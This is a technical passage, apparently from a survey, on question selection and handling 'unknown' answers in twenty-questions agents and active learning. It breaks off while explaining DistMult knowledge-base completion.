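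The heuristic also rewards differences between candidates that are too small to be useful. Suppose eight candidates have averages spaced evenly from −0.35 to 0.35, and players always say yes or no. If each average counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is 3 bits, the highest possible for eight candidates. But the chance of a yes only varies from about one third to two thirds, so the answer provides only 0.04 bits of information. A question whose answer is certain to be yes for four candidates and no for the other four provides a full bit, yet it scores only 1.

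The two agents also guess differently, since the heuristic doesn't use naive Bayes, so the 33-point gap on the smaller table doesn't show how much the recurrent network gained by asking better questions. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with a stronger agent that calculates expected information gain from the same table and guesses by naive Bayes. With 500 characters, 500 questions and three answers, that agent would process about 750,000 probabilities per turn, which is easy for a computer.

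Some evidence suggests that a well-made entropy system can keep up with a trained agent. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in a game with 1,000 famous people to guess and 500 questions to choose from. Their entropy-based system, which had already been in commercial use for over a year, won about 95% of games against simulated players who almost never made mistakes, and the trained agent won 94%.

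In 1,000 games each against real players, the entropy-based system won 71.3% and the trained agent won 75.9%. The trained agent's 4.6-point lead has a typical error of about 2 points, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 18 to 24 points by which both systems' win rates fell when real people replaced simulated players. The simulated players in Chen and colleagues' experiments make mistakes, so the results of those experiments may be less inflated. But the team never tested its agent on real players, arguing that this would spoil people's games and that there would be no complete record of what the players knew.

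### Choosing which facts to ask about

Once the agent has a guess, it wants to ask about entries that are uncertain in its own table but that players can fill. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the row of the character it has guessed.
2. Draw 32 different questions at random, leaving out those it has already asked in this game. The chance of drawing a question is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded answers.
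3. Score the 32 questions by how likely they are to be worth asking, and ask the one with the highest score.
4. Save the answer and return to step 2, until the agent has asked three questions.
5. After collecting 9,000 answers, which takes 3,000 games, add them all to the table and recalculate the scores.

Step 2 favours uncertain entries. An empty entry starts with $N=3$, as if one player had given each answer, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. An entry with 30 answers has a weight of 0.18. The agent is therefore about 3.2 times as likely to draw the empty one. The square root fits because the typical error of an estimated share also falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

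Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because most empty entries are empty for a good reason. Step 3 therefore uses matrix factorisation, a technique from recommender systems. A film service can predict what someone will watch from what similar people have watched. In the same way, the agent predicts which questions suit a character from the questions that already have answers for similar characters. It learns 48 numbers $u_{m1}, \dots, u_{m48}$ for each character $m$ and 48 numbers $v_{n1}, \dots, v_{n48}$ for each question $n$, and combines them into a score:

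$$\hat{y}_{mn} = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{48} h_k\, u_{mk}\, v_{nk}\right)$$

The model also learns the weights $h_k$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for entries with recorded answers and towards 0 for empty ones. If the rows of most basketball players have answers about playing power forward, the question gets a high score for a basketball player whose entry is still empty and a low score for Bill Gates.

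The number of questions drawn in step 2 sets the balance between uncertainty and value. The value score would have no effect if the agent drew only one question, because it would have to ask that one. If it drew every question, it would always ask the one with the highest value, however many answers it already had. Of the numbers Chen and colleagues tried, 32 brought the agent's table closest to the players' without adding many useless entries.

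### How well the agent filled its gaps

To test this procedure, the team removed 20% of the filled entries, about 20,800 in all, from the agent's copy of the 500-character table, while the simulated players kept the full table. The team then measured how many entries the agent filled and how closely its table matched the players'.

The distance between the tables is the average, over all entries, of

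$$\exp\left(\sum_x a(x) \ln \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}\right)$$

where $a(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ in the agent's table and $b(x)$ is its probability in the players' table. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, so a perfect entry contributes 1. Suppose the players' entry for Gates and Microsoft is 26 yes, 2 no and 2 "unknown", and the agent has lost it. The agent's probabilities are then one third each and the entry contributes about 2.1. As the agent collects answers, this falls towards 1.

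An agent that considered only uncertainty filled many entries, but the distance fell slowly because it wasted questions on facts that players didn't know. An agent that considered only value hardly changed its table. The value score is highest for entries that most resemble those with recorded answers, which are the recorded entries themselves, so the agent kept asking questions it already had answers to. The combined method filled fewer entries than the uncertainty-only method but reduced the distance faster. The agent's win rate also rose faster when it could use the new facts.

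Chen and colleagues give examples for Jay Chou, a Chinese singer, and Jimmy Kudo, a character from a Japanese animation.

| | Combined method | Uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Chou | Mainly sings folk songs? No | Died unnaturally? Unknown |
| | Handsome? Yes | Likes human beings? Unknown |
| | Born in Japan? No | From a novel? No |
| Jimmy Kudo | Brave? Yes | Acts only in films? Unknown |
| | From a Japanese animation? Yes | Ever traitorous? Unknown |
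| | Dead? No | A monster? No |

The combined method got a yes or no to all six of its questions, while the uncertainty-only method got one to only two of its six. These are selected examples, but they show why players would find the uncertainty-only method's questions strange. They also show that a question can be answerable without being important. The score doesn't measure whether a fact would help identify the character in a later game or be useful for anything else.

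A more basic problem is that the value score doesn't measure what it is meant to. Chen and colleagues define a valuable question as one that people can answer with yes or no. But the score is trained only on whether an entry has any recorded answers, so an entry for which all thirty players said "unknown" counts as a success. Training it on the share of yes and no answers would be closer to the stated aim. The team also says the agent should stop asking about an entry after too many "unknown" answers, but the published algorithm has no such step.

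Whether an entry has records also depends on what earlier versions of the game asked. If players know a fact but the game has rarely asked about it, the entry looks like one that nobody could fill. The score can therefore learn to repeat the earlier versions' choices of questions.

The test could not reveal this problem because the team removed entries at random from those with records, which are exactly the entries that the score learns to recognise. After the removal, about one in eight of the agent's empty entries had an answer in the players' table. For the rest, the simulated players answered at random. The players' table gives each answer to these questions a probability of one third, which matches the agent's starting assumption, so any answer the agent collected could only increase the distance between the two tables. The test therefore shows that the agent can recover facts of the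 kind already in the table, but not whether it would find new kinds of facts that real players know.

### Facts stored under the wrong name

Chen and colleagues expect asking to produce more accurate facts than inference does, but that depends on the agent guessing the right character. At the 85% win rate, about 1,300 of every 9,000 collected answers would be about a different character from the one the agent guessed, and at the 62% achieved on the full table, about 3,400 would be. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because the agent achieved those win rates with twenty questions rather than 17. The team acknowledges that a wrong guess prevents the agent from learning correct facts, but its algorithm doesn't cover this case.

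Some of the misplaced answers would still be true, because the agent tends to confuse characters who have a lot in common. Jobs and Gates, for example, both founded technology companies. But the answers that distinguish them would be wrong, and those matter most in later games.

A simple remedy would be for the agent to discard the new answers whenever it loses, since the player says at the end whether the guess was right. Each lost game would then waste three questions but add no false facts.

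Discarding answers would not help characters the agent knows very little about, because the agent rarely identifies them. Suppose the right character's row is empty, so each answer has a probability of one third. Another character's row gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 12 of the player's 17 answers and 0.1 to each of the other five. If both characters were equally likely at the start, naive Bayes would make the wrong one about 89 times as likely as the right one. The agent thus collects facts most easily about characters it already knows well.

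Real players would also contribute without knowing it, which Chen and colleagues present as an advantage. But people who don't know their answers are being recorded can't decline, and have no particular reason to answer carefully.

### Dividing the questions

Chen and colleagues based the agent's split of 17 and three on an experiment in which they varied the number of identification questions. More questions led to more wins, and 17 were enough to play well on the smaller table. But the agent learns slowly with only three new answers per game. If an entry needs thirty answers, the agent has to play an average of ten games for every entry it fills. Any single entry takes at least thirty games to fill, because the agent never asks the same question twice in one game.

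An agent that asked fewer identification questions would collect more facts but record more of them under the wrong name. Hu and colleagues' results roughly illustrate this trade-off, although their agent doesn't collect facts. In their nearly error-free simulation, the agent won 80% of games with 14 questions and about 94% with 18. If it spent the rest of its twenty questions on new facts, stopping at 14 would give an average of 4.8 answers per game under the right name and 1.2 under the wrong one. Stopping at 18 would give 1.9 and 0.1. By stopping earlier, the agent would collect more than twice as many correctly placed facts, but a fifth of all its facts would be misplaced. Stopping earlier looks much better if the agent can discard the answers from lost games, though players may tire of an agent that loses one game in five.

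A fixed split also doesn't adapt to the game, even though ten questions are sometimes enough to identify the character and twenty are sometimes too few. Naive Bayes gives the agent a probability for its best guess after every answer, so it could switch to new facts once that probability is high enough. Chen and colleagues suggest learning both parts together as future work.

Padmakumar, Stone and Mooney (2018), in *Learning a Policy for Opportunistic Active Learning*, trained an agent to make this kind of decision in a different game. The agent reads a description, such as "the red box", and has to pick the matching image from four. Before guessing, it can ask about eight other images to improve its understanding of words. It might ask whether one of them is red, which may help with the current description, or whether one is round, which can only help in later games.

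The agent earns 200 points for a correct guess, loses 100 for a wrong one and loses 1 point for each question it asks. For the current game alone, a question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct guess by more than a third of a percentage point. The agent decides using features such as how far ahead its best guess is, how much information it has about each word and how often the word has come up before.

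After a thousand simulated games with new images, the trained agent guessed correctly 44% of the time and took 13 turns on average. An agent with a fixed number of questions took 16 turns and got 29% right, slightly above the 25% expected from chance. When the trained agent lacked information about either its guess or the available questions, it asked far fewer questions, and its advantage in accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

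This game avoids the most serious problem with Learning-to-Ask. The agent asks about an image that both sides can see, so it stores the answer correctly even if its guess is wrong. The size of the improvement may therefore not carry over to twenty questions, where the agent must identify the character before it can use the new facts.

### What later twenty-questions agents changed

Researchers have since concentrated on identifying the target. To give the agent better feedback than a single win or loss after twenty questions, Hu and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate a reward for each question, which raised the win rate in simulation from 89% to 94%. Their agent also updates the probability of every candidate after each answer and uses these probabilities to choose its next question, whereas Chen and colleagues' agent calculates them only for its final guess.

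Hu and colleagues found that their agent did better when it started by treating all characters as equally likely than when it weighted them by popularity, even though the simulated players chose popular characters more often. Weighting by popularity helped the agent guess famous people but made its guesses worse for everyone else. *Learning-to-Ask* recommends using popularity. The best choice may depend on how often players pick obscure characters.

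*Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to medicine. A network that guesses the outcome provides the reward for the agent's questions. More recent agents are language models that write their own questions, so they don't need a fixed list. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), one language model asks the questions and another, which is given the secret topic, answers yes or no.

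In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) reward a model whenever an answer raises the probability it assigns to the secret word. If that probability rises from $b_{t-1}$ to $b_t$, the reward is proportional to $\ln(b_t/b_{t-1})$. A rise from 1% to 4% gives $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, before scaling, and a fall earns no reward. Two small models trained this way identified 24.8% and 33.7% of secret words, compared with 16.5% and 24.4% for the same models trained with a standard method that rewards only the final result. These rates are well below 85% partly because the models had to come up with the word themselves, without a list of candidates.

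Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, object that the probability of one target can change even when the agent has gained little real information. They instead reward expected information gain and add a bonus for a correct guess. The model estimates the gain by listing possible targets and predicting the answer for each. The method more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but raised that of a model twice the size by only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants.

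This kind of training moves the heavy computation out of the game. The trained model only has to write a question, so it was 25 to 36 times faster than the method of Choudhury and colleagues, which estimates information gain before every question.

But gaps in a model's knowledge can mislead it when it scores its own questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a larger model to predict the answers, and calculates the gain over a fixed list of 200 animals. It also trains the model that plays to reason before each question. The trained model solved more games than Choudhury and colleagues' method in most categories, and took 39 seconds per game instead of 40 minutes.

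Kriz and colleagues trained a model with a list of 100 mammals and then had it guess animals in general. It did worse on non-mammals than a model that had received no such training. Asking whether the target was a mammal had earned almost no reward in training, because the answer was always yes. The model also did worse on mammals than one trained with a list of 100 varied animals.

None of these language-model agents adds the answers to a knowledge base. Their simulated respondents also know much more than a typical player. In Hartmann and colleagues' work, the respondents can only say yes or no, apart from confirming a correct guess. In Kriz and colleagues' work, they can also say "maybe", but this is for questions with no clear answer, such as whether an animal is cute, and not for when the respondent doesn't know.

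## What to do when people answer "unknown"

Real people will often answer an agent's questions with "unknown", and their reasons vary. Suppose the agent asks whether a certain woman's husband is an actor. The table lists four reasons a player might say "unknown" and what the agent should do in each case.

| Reason | In this example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent doesn't know | The player has no idea whom she married | Ask someone else, and expect that others may not know either |
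| The question doesn't apply | She has never married | Store that as a fact and drop all questions about her husband |
| The wording is unclear | The player can't tell whether a former husband counts | Reword the question and ask again |
| The respondent won't say | The player considers her marriage private | Stop pressing this player, and don't treat the answer as ignorance |

The agent can act on these reasons only if it can tell them apart. The surest way is to offer separate answers, such as "I don't know" and "doesn't apply", although this makes each question slower to answer. Otherwise the agent has to look for patterns in the answers. If players say "unknown" to a question about nearly every character, the question is probably badly worded. If they say it mostly about one kind of character, such as unmarried people, the question probably doesn't apply to that kind. If one player says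 it to nearly every question, that player may be in a hurry or unwilling to answer.

Unwilling respondents can be hard to spot. *Silent Identities*, an analysis of "not sure" answers in surveys, suggests that some people who say they are not sure whether they own a gun distrust political institutions and don't want to reveal that they own one. Analysts should not delete these answers, because people don't give them at random.

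### Discounting a question by its response probability

The simplest way to account for "unknown" is to multiply the value of an answer by the probability of getting one. A question that would give 1 bit of information but that only 30% of people can answer scores 0.3, while one that would give half a bit and that 90% can answer scores 0.45, so the agent asks the second question.

Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*, propose this rule for active learning. Let $I(q)$ be any measure of how informative the answer to question $q$ would be, and let $r(q)$ be its response probability. The agent chooses the questions with the highest expected utility:

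$$\text{EU}(q) = r(q)\, I(q)$$

A separate model estimates $r(q)$, usually from records of which questions people have answered before.

Without this correction, active learning can get stuck. If nobody answers questions about a topic, the agent stays uncertain about it and so keeps asking. Robinson and colleagues compare the most extreme cases to black holes that absorb the agent's whole budget.

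They simulated this with respondents who answered about 30% of questions overall. When every question was equally likely to be answered, the agent learned more slowly than usual but kept improving. When questions about one region of the data had only a 0.1% chance of being answered, the agent stopped improving, and in some cases its predictions got worse as it collected more labels.

The estimates of $r(q)$ can be wrong, especially for questions that the agent has rarely asked. Robinson and colleagues therefore replace each estimate with an optimistic one, the 95th percentile of the probability distribution over possible values of $r(q)$. Suppose the agent initially treats every response probability as equally likely. It then asks one question three times and gets no answers, and asks a second question 98 times and gets 19 answers. Its average estimate is 20% for both. But the 95th percentile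 is 53% for the first question and only 27% for the second, so the agent gives the first question another chance.

They tested this version on records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model had to predict whether people who click on a product will buy it. Showing someone a product counted as asking a question, and a click counted as a response. Over 25 rounds of 5,000 products each, the correction made the model up to 10% better at ranking buyers above non-buyers. The improvement shrank when the estimates of who would click were less accurate. Letting the agent ask unanswered questions again made very little difference.

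Shoppers ignore most of the products they see, so an agent can gain a lot by predicting their clicks. Paid annotators abstain much less often. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired people to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections and told them to enter 0 if they were unsure. On average, the annotators entered 0 for 3% to 8% of the texts. At these rates, discounting questions that people may not answer can change only a few of the agent's choices.

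### Learning the response probabilities while asking

An agent with no records of past responses has to learn which people answer which questions as it asks them. In *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019) give the agent two sets of beliefs, one about the correct labels and one about when the respondent abstains. A label updates both, while an abstention updates only the beliefs about abstaining.

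Suppose a respondent is equally likely to be a sports fan, who answers "unknown" to 10% of sports questions, or a non-fan, who answers "unknown" to 80%. The agent expects a 45% chance of "unknown" on its first sports question. If it gets that answer, the odds become 8 to 1 that the respondent isn't a fan, and the chance of "unknown" on the next sports question rises to 72%.

To choose a question, the agent calculates

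$$1 - a^2 - (1-a)^2 \sum_y p_y^2$$

where $a$ is the expected abstention rate and $p_y$ is the probability that the correct label is $y$. This is the probability that two independent guesses about the respondent's reply would differ, if the agent drew both from its current beliefs. An abstention counts as one more possible reply.

The formula can score a question higher when some people can't answer it. For a question with two equally likely labels, the score is 0.5 if everyone answers, rises to 0.67 if a third of people abstain, and falls back to 0.5 if two thirds do. An agent using the formula would prefer question B from the earlier example, which half of respondents can't answer (a score of 0.625), to question A, which everyone can (0.5). This happens because the agent is also trying to learn which questions the respondent will skip. That is useful if it will work with the same person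 for a long time, but much less so if it meets a stranger in every game.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that Golovin and Krause's 63% guarantee for greedy questioning also holds on average for their own agent. A second version, which picks the question whose most likely reply has the lowest probability, has the same guarantee in the worst case. But both guarantees are about the total probability of the combinations of labels and abstentions that the agent rules out, so an agent could do well by learning mainly which questions people won't answer. The proofs also assume that the correct labels and the pattern of abstentions are independent before the agent asks any questions.

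In experiments, the agent could ask 300 questions to learn how to sort online posts into two topics. In one test, the respondent skipped posts that belonged to neither topic, a case of "doesn't apply". Both versions beat ordinary active learning and random choice when such posts made up more than 40% of the pool. When the respondent skipped easy posts, both versions beat those methods at abstention rates above 50%. When the respondent skipped hard posts, as people who don't know the answer would, both versions helped only at abstention rates between 20% and 40%. At other rates, neither did much better than choosing posts at random.

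Both versions did far better when they started with good estimates of the abstention rates. With those estimates, they beat every alternative, even when the respondent skipped hard posts. However, Nguyen and colleagues derived the estimates from the respondent's abstentions across all the training posts, which a new agent would not have. An agent could get similar estimates from earlier sessions with the same person. Robinson and colleagues also tested the average-case version on the Taobao data, where it did about as well as making no correction.

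### When "unknown" is itself evidence

Discounting assumes that an "unknown" answer gives no information. This is correct for question B, because respondents are equally likely to say "unknown" whoever the target is.

Another question, C, is about the same eight equally likely people. Every respondent says yes for two of them and no for another two. Nobody knows the answer for the remaining four.

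| | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes / no / "unknown" | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Candidates left after yes or no | 4 | 2 |
| Candidates left after "unknown" | 8 | 4 |
| Expected information gain | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

The two questions have the same reply frequencies, but C yields three times as much information on average. A yes to C leaves two candidates, a gain of 2 bits, and happens a quarter of the time, so it contributes 0.5 bits to the average. A no contributes the same amount. An "unknown" leaves four candidates, a gain of 1 bit, and happens half the time, so it also contributes 0.5 bits, bringing the average to 1.5 bits.

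The gain can also be divided according to what the agent learns. Let $R$ be 1 if the respondent gives a substantive answer and 0 if not, and let $I$ stand for the expected information about the target $T$. Then

$$I(T;Y) = I(T;R) + P(R=1)\, I(T;Y \mid R=1)$$

The term $I(T;R)$ measures what the agent learns from whether it gets an answer. The second term measures what it learns from the content of the answer, weighted by the response probability. The two terms are 0 and 0.5 bits for B, and 1 and 0.5 bits for C. An agent that uses only the second term would rate B and C equally.

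Real questions fall between these extremes, and $I(T;R)$ is small unless response rates differ a lot between candidates. If people say "unknown" 60% of the time for half the candidates and 40% of the time for the other half, the agent gains only 0.03 bits from seeing whether they answer. If the rates are 90% and 10%, it gains 0.53 bits. The agent also needs to know those rates in advance, so this method works best with a table like the one in Learning-to-Ask, which records how often players said "unknown" about each character.

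Abstentions can also indicate how far to trust the people who do answer. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents were. Confidence is not the same as accuracy, but if a third of players don't know whether Tim Duncan played power forward, the agent has some reason to collect more answers from the rest before relying on them.

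### What an abstention reveals to a program that is learning to classify

In active learning, people are often less likely to answer when an example is hard to classify. An abstention then suggests that the example lies near the boundary between two categories, which the program is trying to locate. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, calculate how useful this information is.

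They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation would determine the unknown numbers, or parameters, in a model. If the agent asks about example $x$, it can expect to gain

$$K(x) = r(x)\,J(x) + r(x)\{1 - r(x)\}\,q(x)q(x)^\top$$

Here $r(x)$ is the response probability and $J(x)$ is the information in the label, so $r(x)J(x)$ is the familiar discounted value. The rest of the expression is the information in whether a label arrives. The vector $q(x)$ measures how strongly the odds of a response depend on each parameter, and $r(x)\{1-r(x)\}$ measures how unpredictable the response is. This factor is largest when the respondent is as likely to answer as not, and close to zero when the agent already knows what will happen. The agent then gives more weight to information that would reduce classification errors.

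The response is worthless to the classifier if it doesn't depend on the classifier's parameters at all. It is also worthless if something else explains the dependence equally well. Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the part of $q(x)$ that concerns the classifier, and let $q_\eta(x)$ be the part that concerns the respondent's habits, such as a general reluctance to answer. The response adds nothing exactly when

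$$q_\theta(x) = B\,q_\eta(x)$$

for some fixed matrix $B$ and every example that the agent might ask about, leaving aside those whose response is certain. Suppose an annotator skips a third of the examples. If the agent can't tell whether the examples are hard or the annotator is reluctant, the skipped examples reveal nothing about the boundary. To separate these explanations, the agent has to ask about examples of varying difficulty. An agent that asks only about the most uncertain examples can't do this.

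The benefit was small in simulations. When abstention depended moderately on difficulty, including the response term in the score lowered the avoidable error after 900 questions by 23%, or about 0.01 percentage points. In five other settings with informative abstentions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. When abstentions carried no information, the agent that looked for information in them made slightly more errors than one that only discounted.

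Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also used real abstentions from the data that Totakura and colleagues collected. Ten annotators had sorted 2,999 consumer complaints about financial services into six categories. They answered 97% of the time for the easiest tenth of complaints, as ranked by a model, and 83% of the time for the hardest tenth. Whenever an annotator had given any category, the agent received the correct one, so the results leave out the effect of wrong answers. Each agent started with the same 300 questions and then chose more. The table shows the percentage of new complaints that each agent misclassified.

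| Method | 150 more questions | 300 | 450 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.0 | 25.4 | 25.0 | 24.7 |
| Entropy sampling | 24.6 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| Expected reduction in errors, ignoring abstention | 25.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| The same, discounted by response probability | 25.8 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| The same, also using the response as evidence | 25.8 | 24.3 | 23.5 | 23.1 |

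With 450 and 600 questions, the agent that used responses as evidence did better than the discounting agent by about 0.12 percentage points, which means it got roughly one more complaint right out of the 900 in each test. The difference is statistically significant overall, but for only one of the ten annotators individually. With 150 questions, entropy sampling, which asks about the most uncertain complaints, was better by more than a percentage point. Discounting made no visible difference at any budget, as expected when people answer 92% of the time.

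### When abstentions help to find a boundary

In theory, "unknown" answers can be much more useful than this. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies an agent that is looking for a boundary, such as the year a house was built. The agent can ask people whether the house was built before a given year. Most people can answer for 1700 or 2000, but fewer can answer for years close to the true date.

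Suppose the agent knows that the date lies between 1800 and 2000, and asks different people about 1850, 1900 and 1950. If clearly more people answer for 1850 than for 1900, the date must be closer to 1900 than to 1850, and the agent can rule out everything before 1850 without looking at whether people said yes or no. The agent also compares the yes and no answers, and uses whichever evidence becomes conclusive first.

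For this to lead to the right date, abstentions must never become rarer closer to the boundary, and people who answer must be right at least half the time. For abstentions to save questions, they must also become steadily more common near the boundary. If $f(d)$ is the response probability at distance $d$, there must be some fixed fraction $c$ such that

$$f(b) \leq (1-c)\,f(a) \quad \text{whenever} \quad b \leq \tfrac{2}{3}a$$

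Moving a third closer to the boundary must always reduce the probability of a response by at least the fraction $c$. When this condition holds, the number of questions the agent needs doesn't depend on how often the answers are wrong. If instead 68% of people abstain for every year within a few decades of the true date, abstentions can't guide the agent within that range, and it has to rely on the answers.

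Yan and colleagues also compare abstentions with errors. Suppose the chance that a person doesn't know the answer to a question at distance $d$ from the boundary is $1 - d^\gamma$. One group guesses at random when they don't know, while another abstains and is never wrong. To find the boundary to within $\varepsilon$, the agent needs about $\varepsilon^{-2\gamma}$ questions if people guess and $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$ if they abstain. With $\gamma = 1$ and a precision of 1% of the range, that is roughly 10,000 questions against 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An agent should therefore make it easy for people to say "I don't know".

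Yan and colleagues argue that an abstention, unlike a wrong answer, never misleads the agent, but this is true only if people abstain because the question is close to the boundary. If they instead avoid questions about the 1940s because the war is a painful subject, the agent might settle on a wartime date for a house from 1900.

### Facts that few people know

An agent that avoids questions people can't answer will also miss knowledge that only a few people have. If one player in fifty knows a fact, the agent scores the question about it at a fiftieth of the answer's value, so it will nearly always choose a question that everyone can answer instead. The value score in Learning-to-Ask has a similar effect, because it favours questions that already have recorded answers for similar characters.

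In principle, the problem corrects itself, because easy questions become less informative as the agent collects answers to them, and the hard ones eventually score higher. In a 500-round simulation by Robinson and colleagues, the agent spent roughly the first 125 rounds asking almost only in the region where people responded, and later moved on to the other region. But an agent with 18 million empty entries and a few questions per game will not run out of easy questions.

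The missing answers can also make the agent's conclusions wrong. In one of Robinson and colleagues' four artificial datasets, the examples formed a U shape, and people rarely answered questions about one side of it. An agent that discounted those questions learned a rule that fitted the other side well but failed on the whole dataset. It did worse than an agent that didn't discount them. When the researchers made the region with few answers large enough, the best rule for the remaining examples was the reverse of the correct one.

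How serious "unknown" answers are depends on why people give them. If people give them completely at random, the agent only loses time. If they depend on something the agent can observe, such as the topic, it can at least predict what it will know less about. The hardest case, which Robinson and colleagues leave aside, is when they depend on something the agent can't observe.

The hardest case is when people's willingness to answer depends on what their answer would be, as it may with gun ownership. Suppose 40 of 100 people own a gun, and half of the owners say "not sure". The agent gets 20 yeses, 60 noes and 20 "not sure" answers. If it discards the "not sure" answers, it will conclude that 25% of people own a gun. Asking more people won't help, because the estimate will converge on 25%. If the agent keeps the "not sure" answers, it can at least tell that the true share is between 20% and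 40%.

### Asking someone else

When one person doesn't know the answer, another often does. Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning therefore has the agent choose the question and the respondent together. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, score each combination of a question $x$ and a respondent $o$ as

$$U(x,o) = \frac{P_r(x,o)\,P_c(x,o)\,V(x,o)}{C(x,o)}$$

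where $P_r$ is the chance that the respondent answers, $P_c$ is the chance that the answer is correct, $V$ is what the answer is worth and $C$ is the price. The table shows invented figures for an answer worth 1 point.

| | Chance of an answer | Chance that it is correct | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, ordinary player | 90% | 95% | 1 | 0.86 |
| Easy question, specialist | 99% | 99% | 4 | 0.25 |
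| Obscure question, ordinary player | 20% | 80% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Obscure question, specialist | 95% | 98% | 4 | 0.23 |

The agent should ask the player the easy question and the specialist the obscure one, even though the specialist costs four times as much. The obscure question still scores much lower than the easy one, so the agent needs to give rare facts a higher value $V$ to collect them before it runs out of common ones.

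The formula also counts a wrong answer as zero, even though it can do harm. If the specialist and the player had the same score, the specialist would usually be the better choice, because the specialist is less likely to put a false fact into the knowledge base.

A laboratory that labels samples for a fee may state these probabilities in its contract. Otherwise, Wray and Zilberstein have the agent spend part of its budget on a trial. The agent groups similar examples and asks each respondent about a typical example from each group. If someone doesn't answer, the agent assumes they probably won't answer about similar examples either, which Wray and Zilberstein acknowledge is a strong assumption. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* avoids a separate trial by having the agent learn how accurate each source is while it collects labels.

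Wray and Zilberstein's agent also plans ahead. It tracks how many of its labels are probably correct and whether the last respondent answered. After a question goes unanswered, it applies a penalty to every respondent who might not answer, which makes it more likely to choose someone reliable. This agent matched or beat Donmez and Carbonell's original methods in five scenarios with different kinds of respondents, each on two datasets.

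With real annotators, it seems better to ask several people than to look for the best one. Totakura and colleagues compared eight methods and found that those that gave the same text to several annotators tended to do better than those that picked only one. The results varied, however, and one method that picked a single annotator did about as well as the others on news articles but worst of all on film plots. When an annotator abstained, the program discarded the text, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gain by passing unanswered questions to someone else.

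Their data suggest that the agent could gain a lot. Individual annotators sorted 79% of the consumer complaints correctly on average, but all ten were wrong about only 36 of the 3,000 complaints. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since there were only six categories. The agent would also have to work out which annotator to believe.

In twenty questions, the agent can't choose who answers, but it can choose when to ask a question. Someone who has picked an obscure basketball player probably knows a lot about basketball. The agent could save its hardest basketball questions for such games, and use that person's earlier answers to judge when to ask them.

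### When to give up on a question

Asking the same person again doesn't help if they don't know the answer, so the agent should count how many different people have failed to answer, not how many times it has asked.

The optimistic estimate of the response probability provides a simple rule for retiring a question. If $n$ people in a row have said "unknown", and the agent started out treating every response probability as equally likely, the 95th percentile is

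$$1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

This optimistic estimate is 24% after ten people in a row answer "unknown" and 9% after thirty. The agent should give up once the estimate multiplied by the value of an answer is less than the cost of asking. It should stop after four people if an answer is worth twice the cost of asking, and after 28 if an answer is worth ten times the cost.

The rule assumes that the people who answered "unknown" are similar to those the agent could ask next. If 28 ordinary players don't know which position someone played, the agent has learned little about whether a sports journalist would know. It should stop asking ordinary players the question, but keep a record of it in case it meets a specialist.

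## Filling gaps by inference instead of asking

An agent can work out some missing facts without asking anyone. If its knowledge base records that Chicago is in Illinois and Illinois is in the USA, it can add that Chicago is in the USA. Passive completion goes further and predicts facts that are only probable, using regularities a program has learned from the stored facts. The program can do this for every gap at once without taking up anyone's time. An agent that can ask only a few questions therefore has to judge which gaps it can safely leave to prediction.

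### How DistMult scores a possible fact

Many completion programs use embeddings, which represent each entity and each relation as a list of numbers. A simple and widely used example is DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, introduced. It scores a triple with head $h$, relation $r$ and tail $t$ by multiplying their numbers in each position and adding up the results:

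$$s(h,r,t) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k\, r_k\, t_k$$

A higher score means the triple is more plausible. Yang and colleagues used 100 numbers per entity, but two are enough to show how the method works. The numbers below are invented.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| USA | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | −1 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paris | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chicago | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Training needs false triples as well as true ones, but a knowledge base normally stores only true ones. The program therefore makes its own by replacing the head or tail of a stored triple with a random entity. From (Boston, located in, USA) it might make (Boston, located in, France). It then changes the numbers to reduce

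$$\max\{0,\; 1 + s(\text{corrupted}) - s(\text{stored})\}$$

which is zero once the stored triple scores at least 1 point more than the corrupted one.

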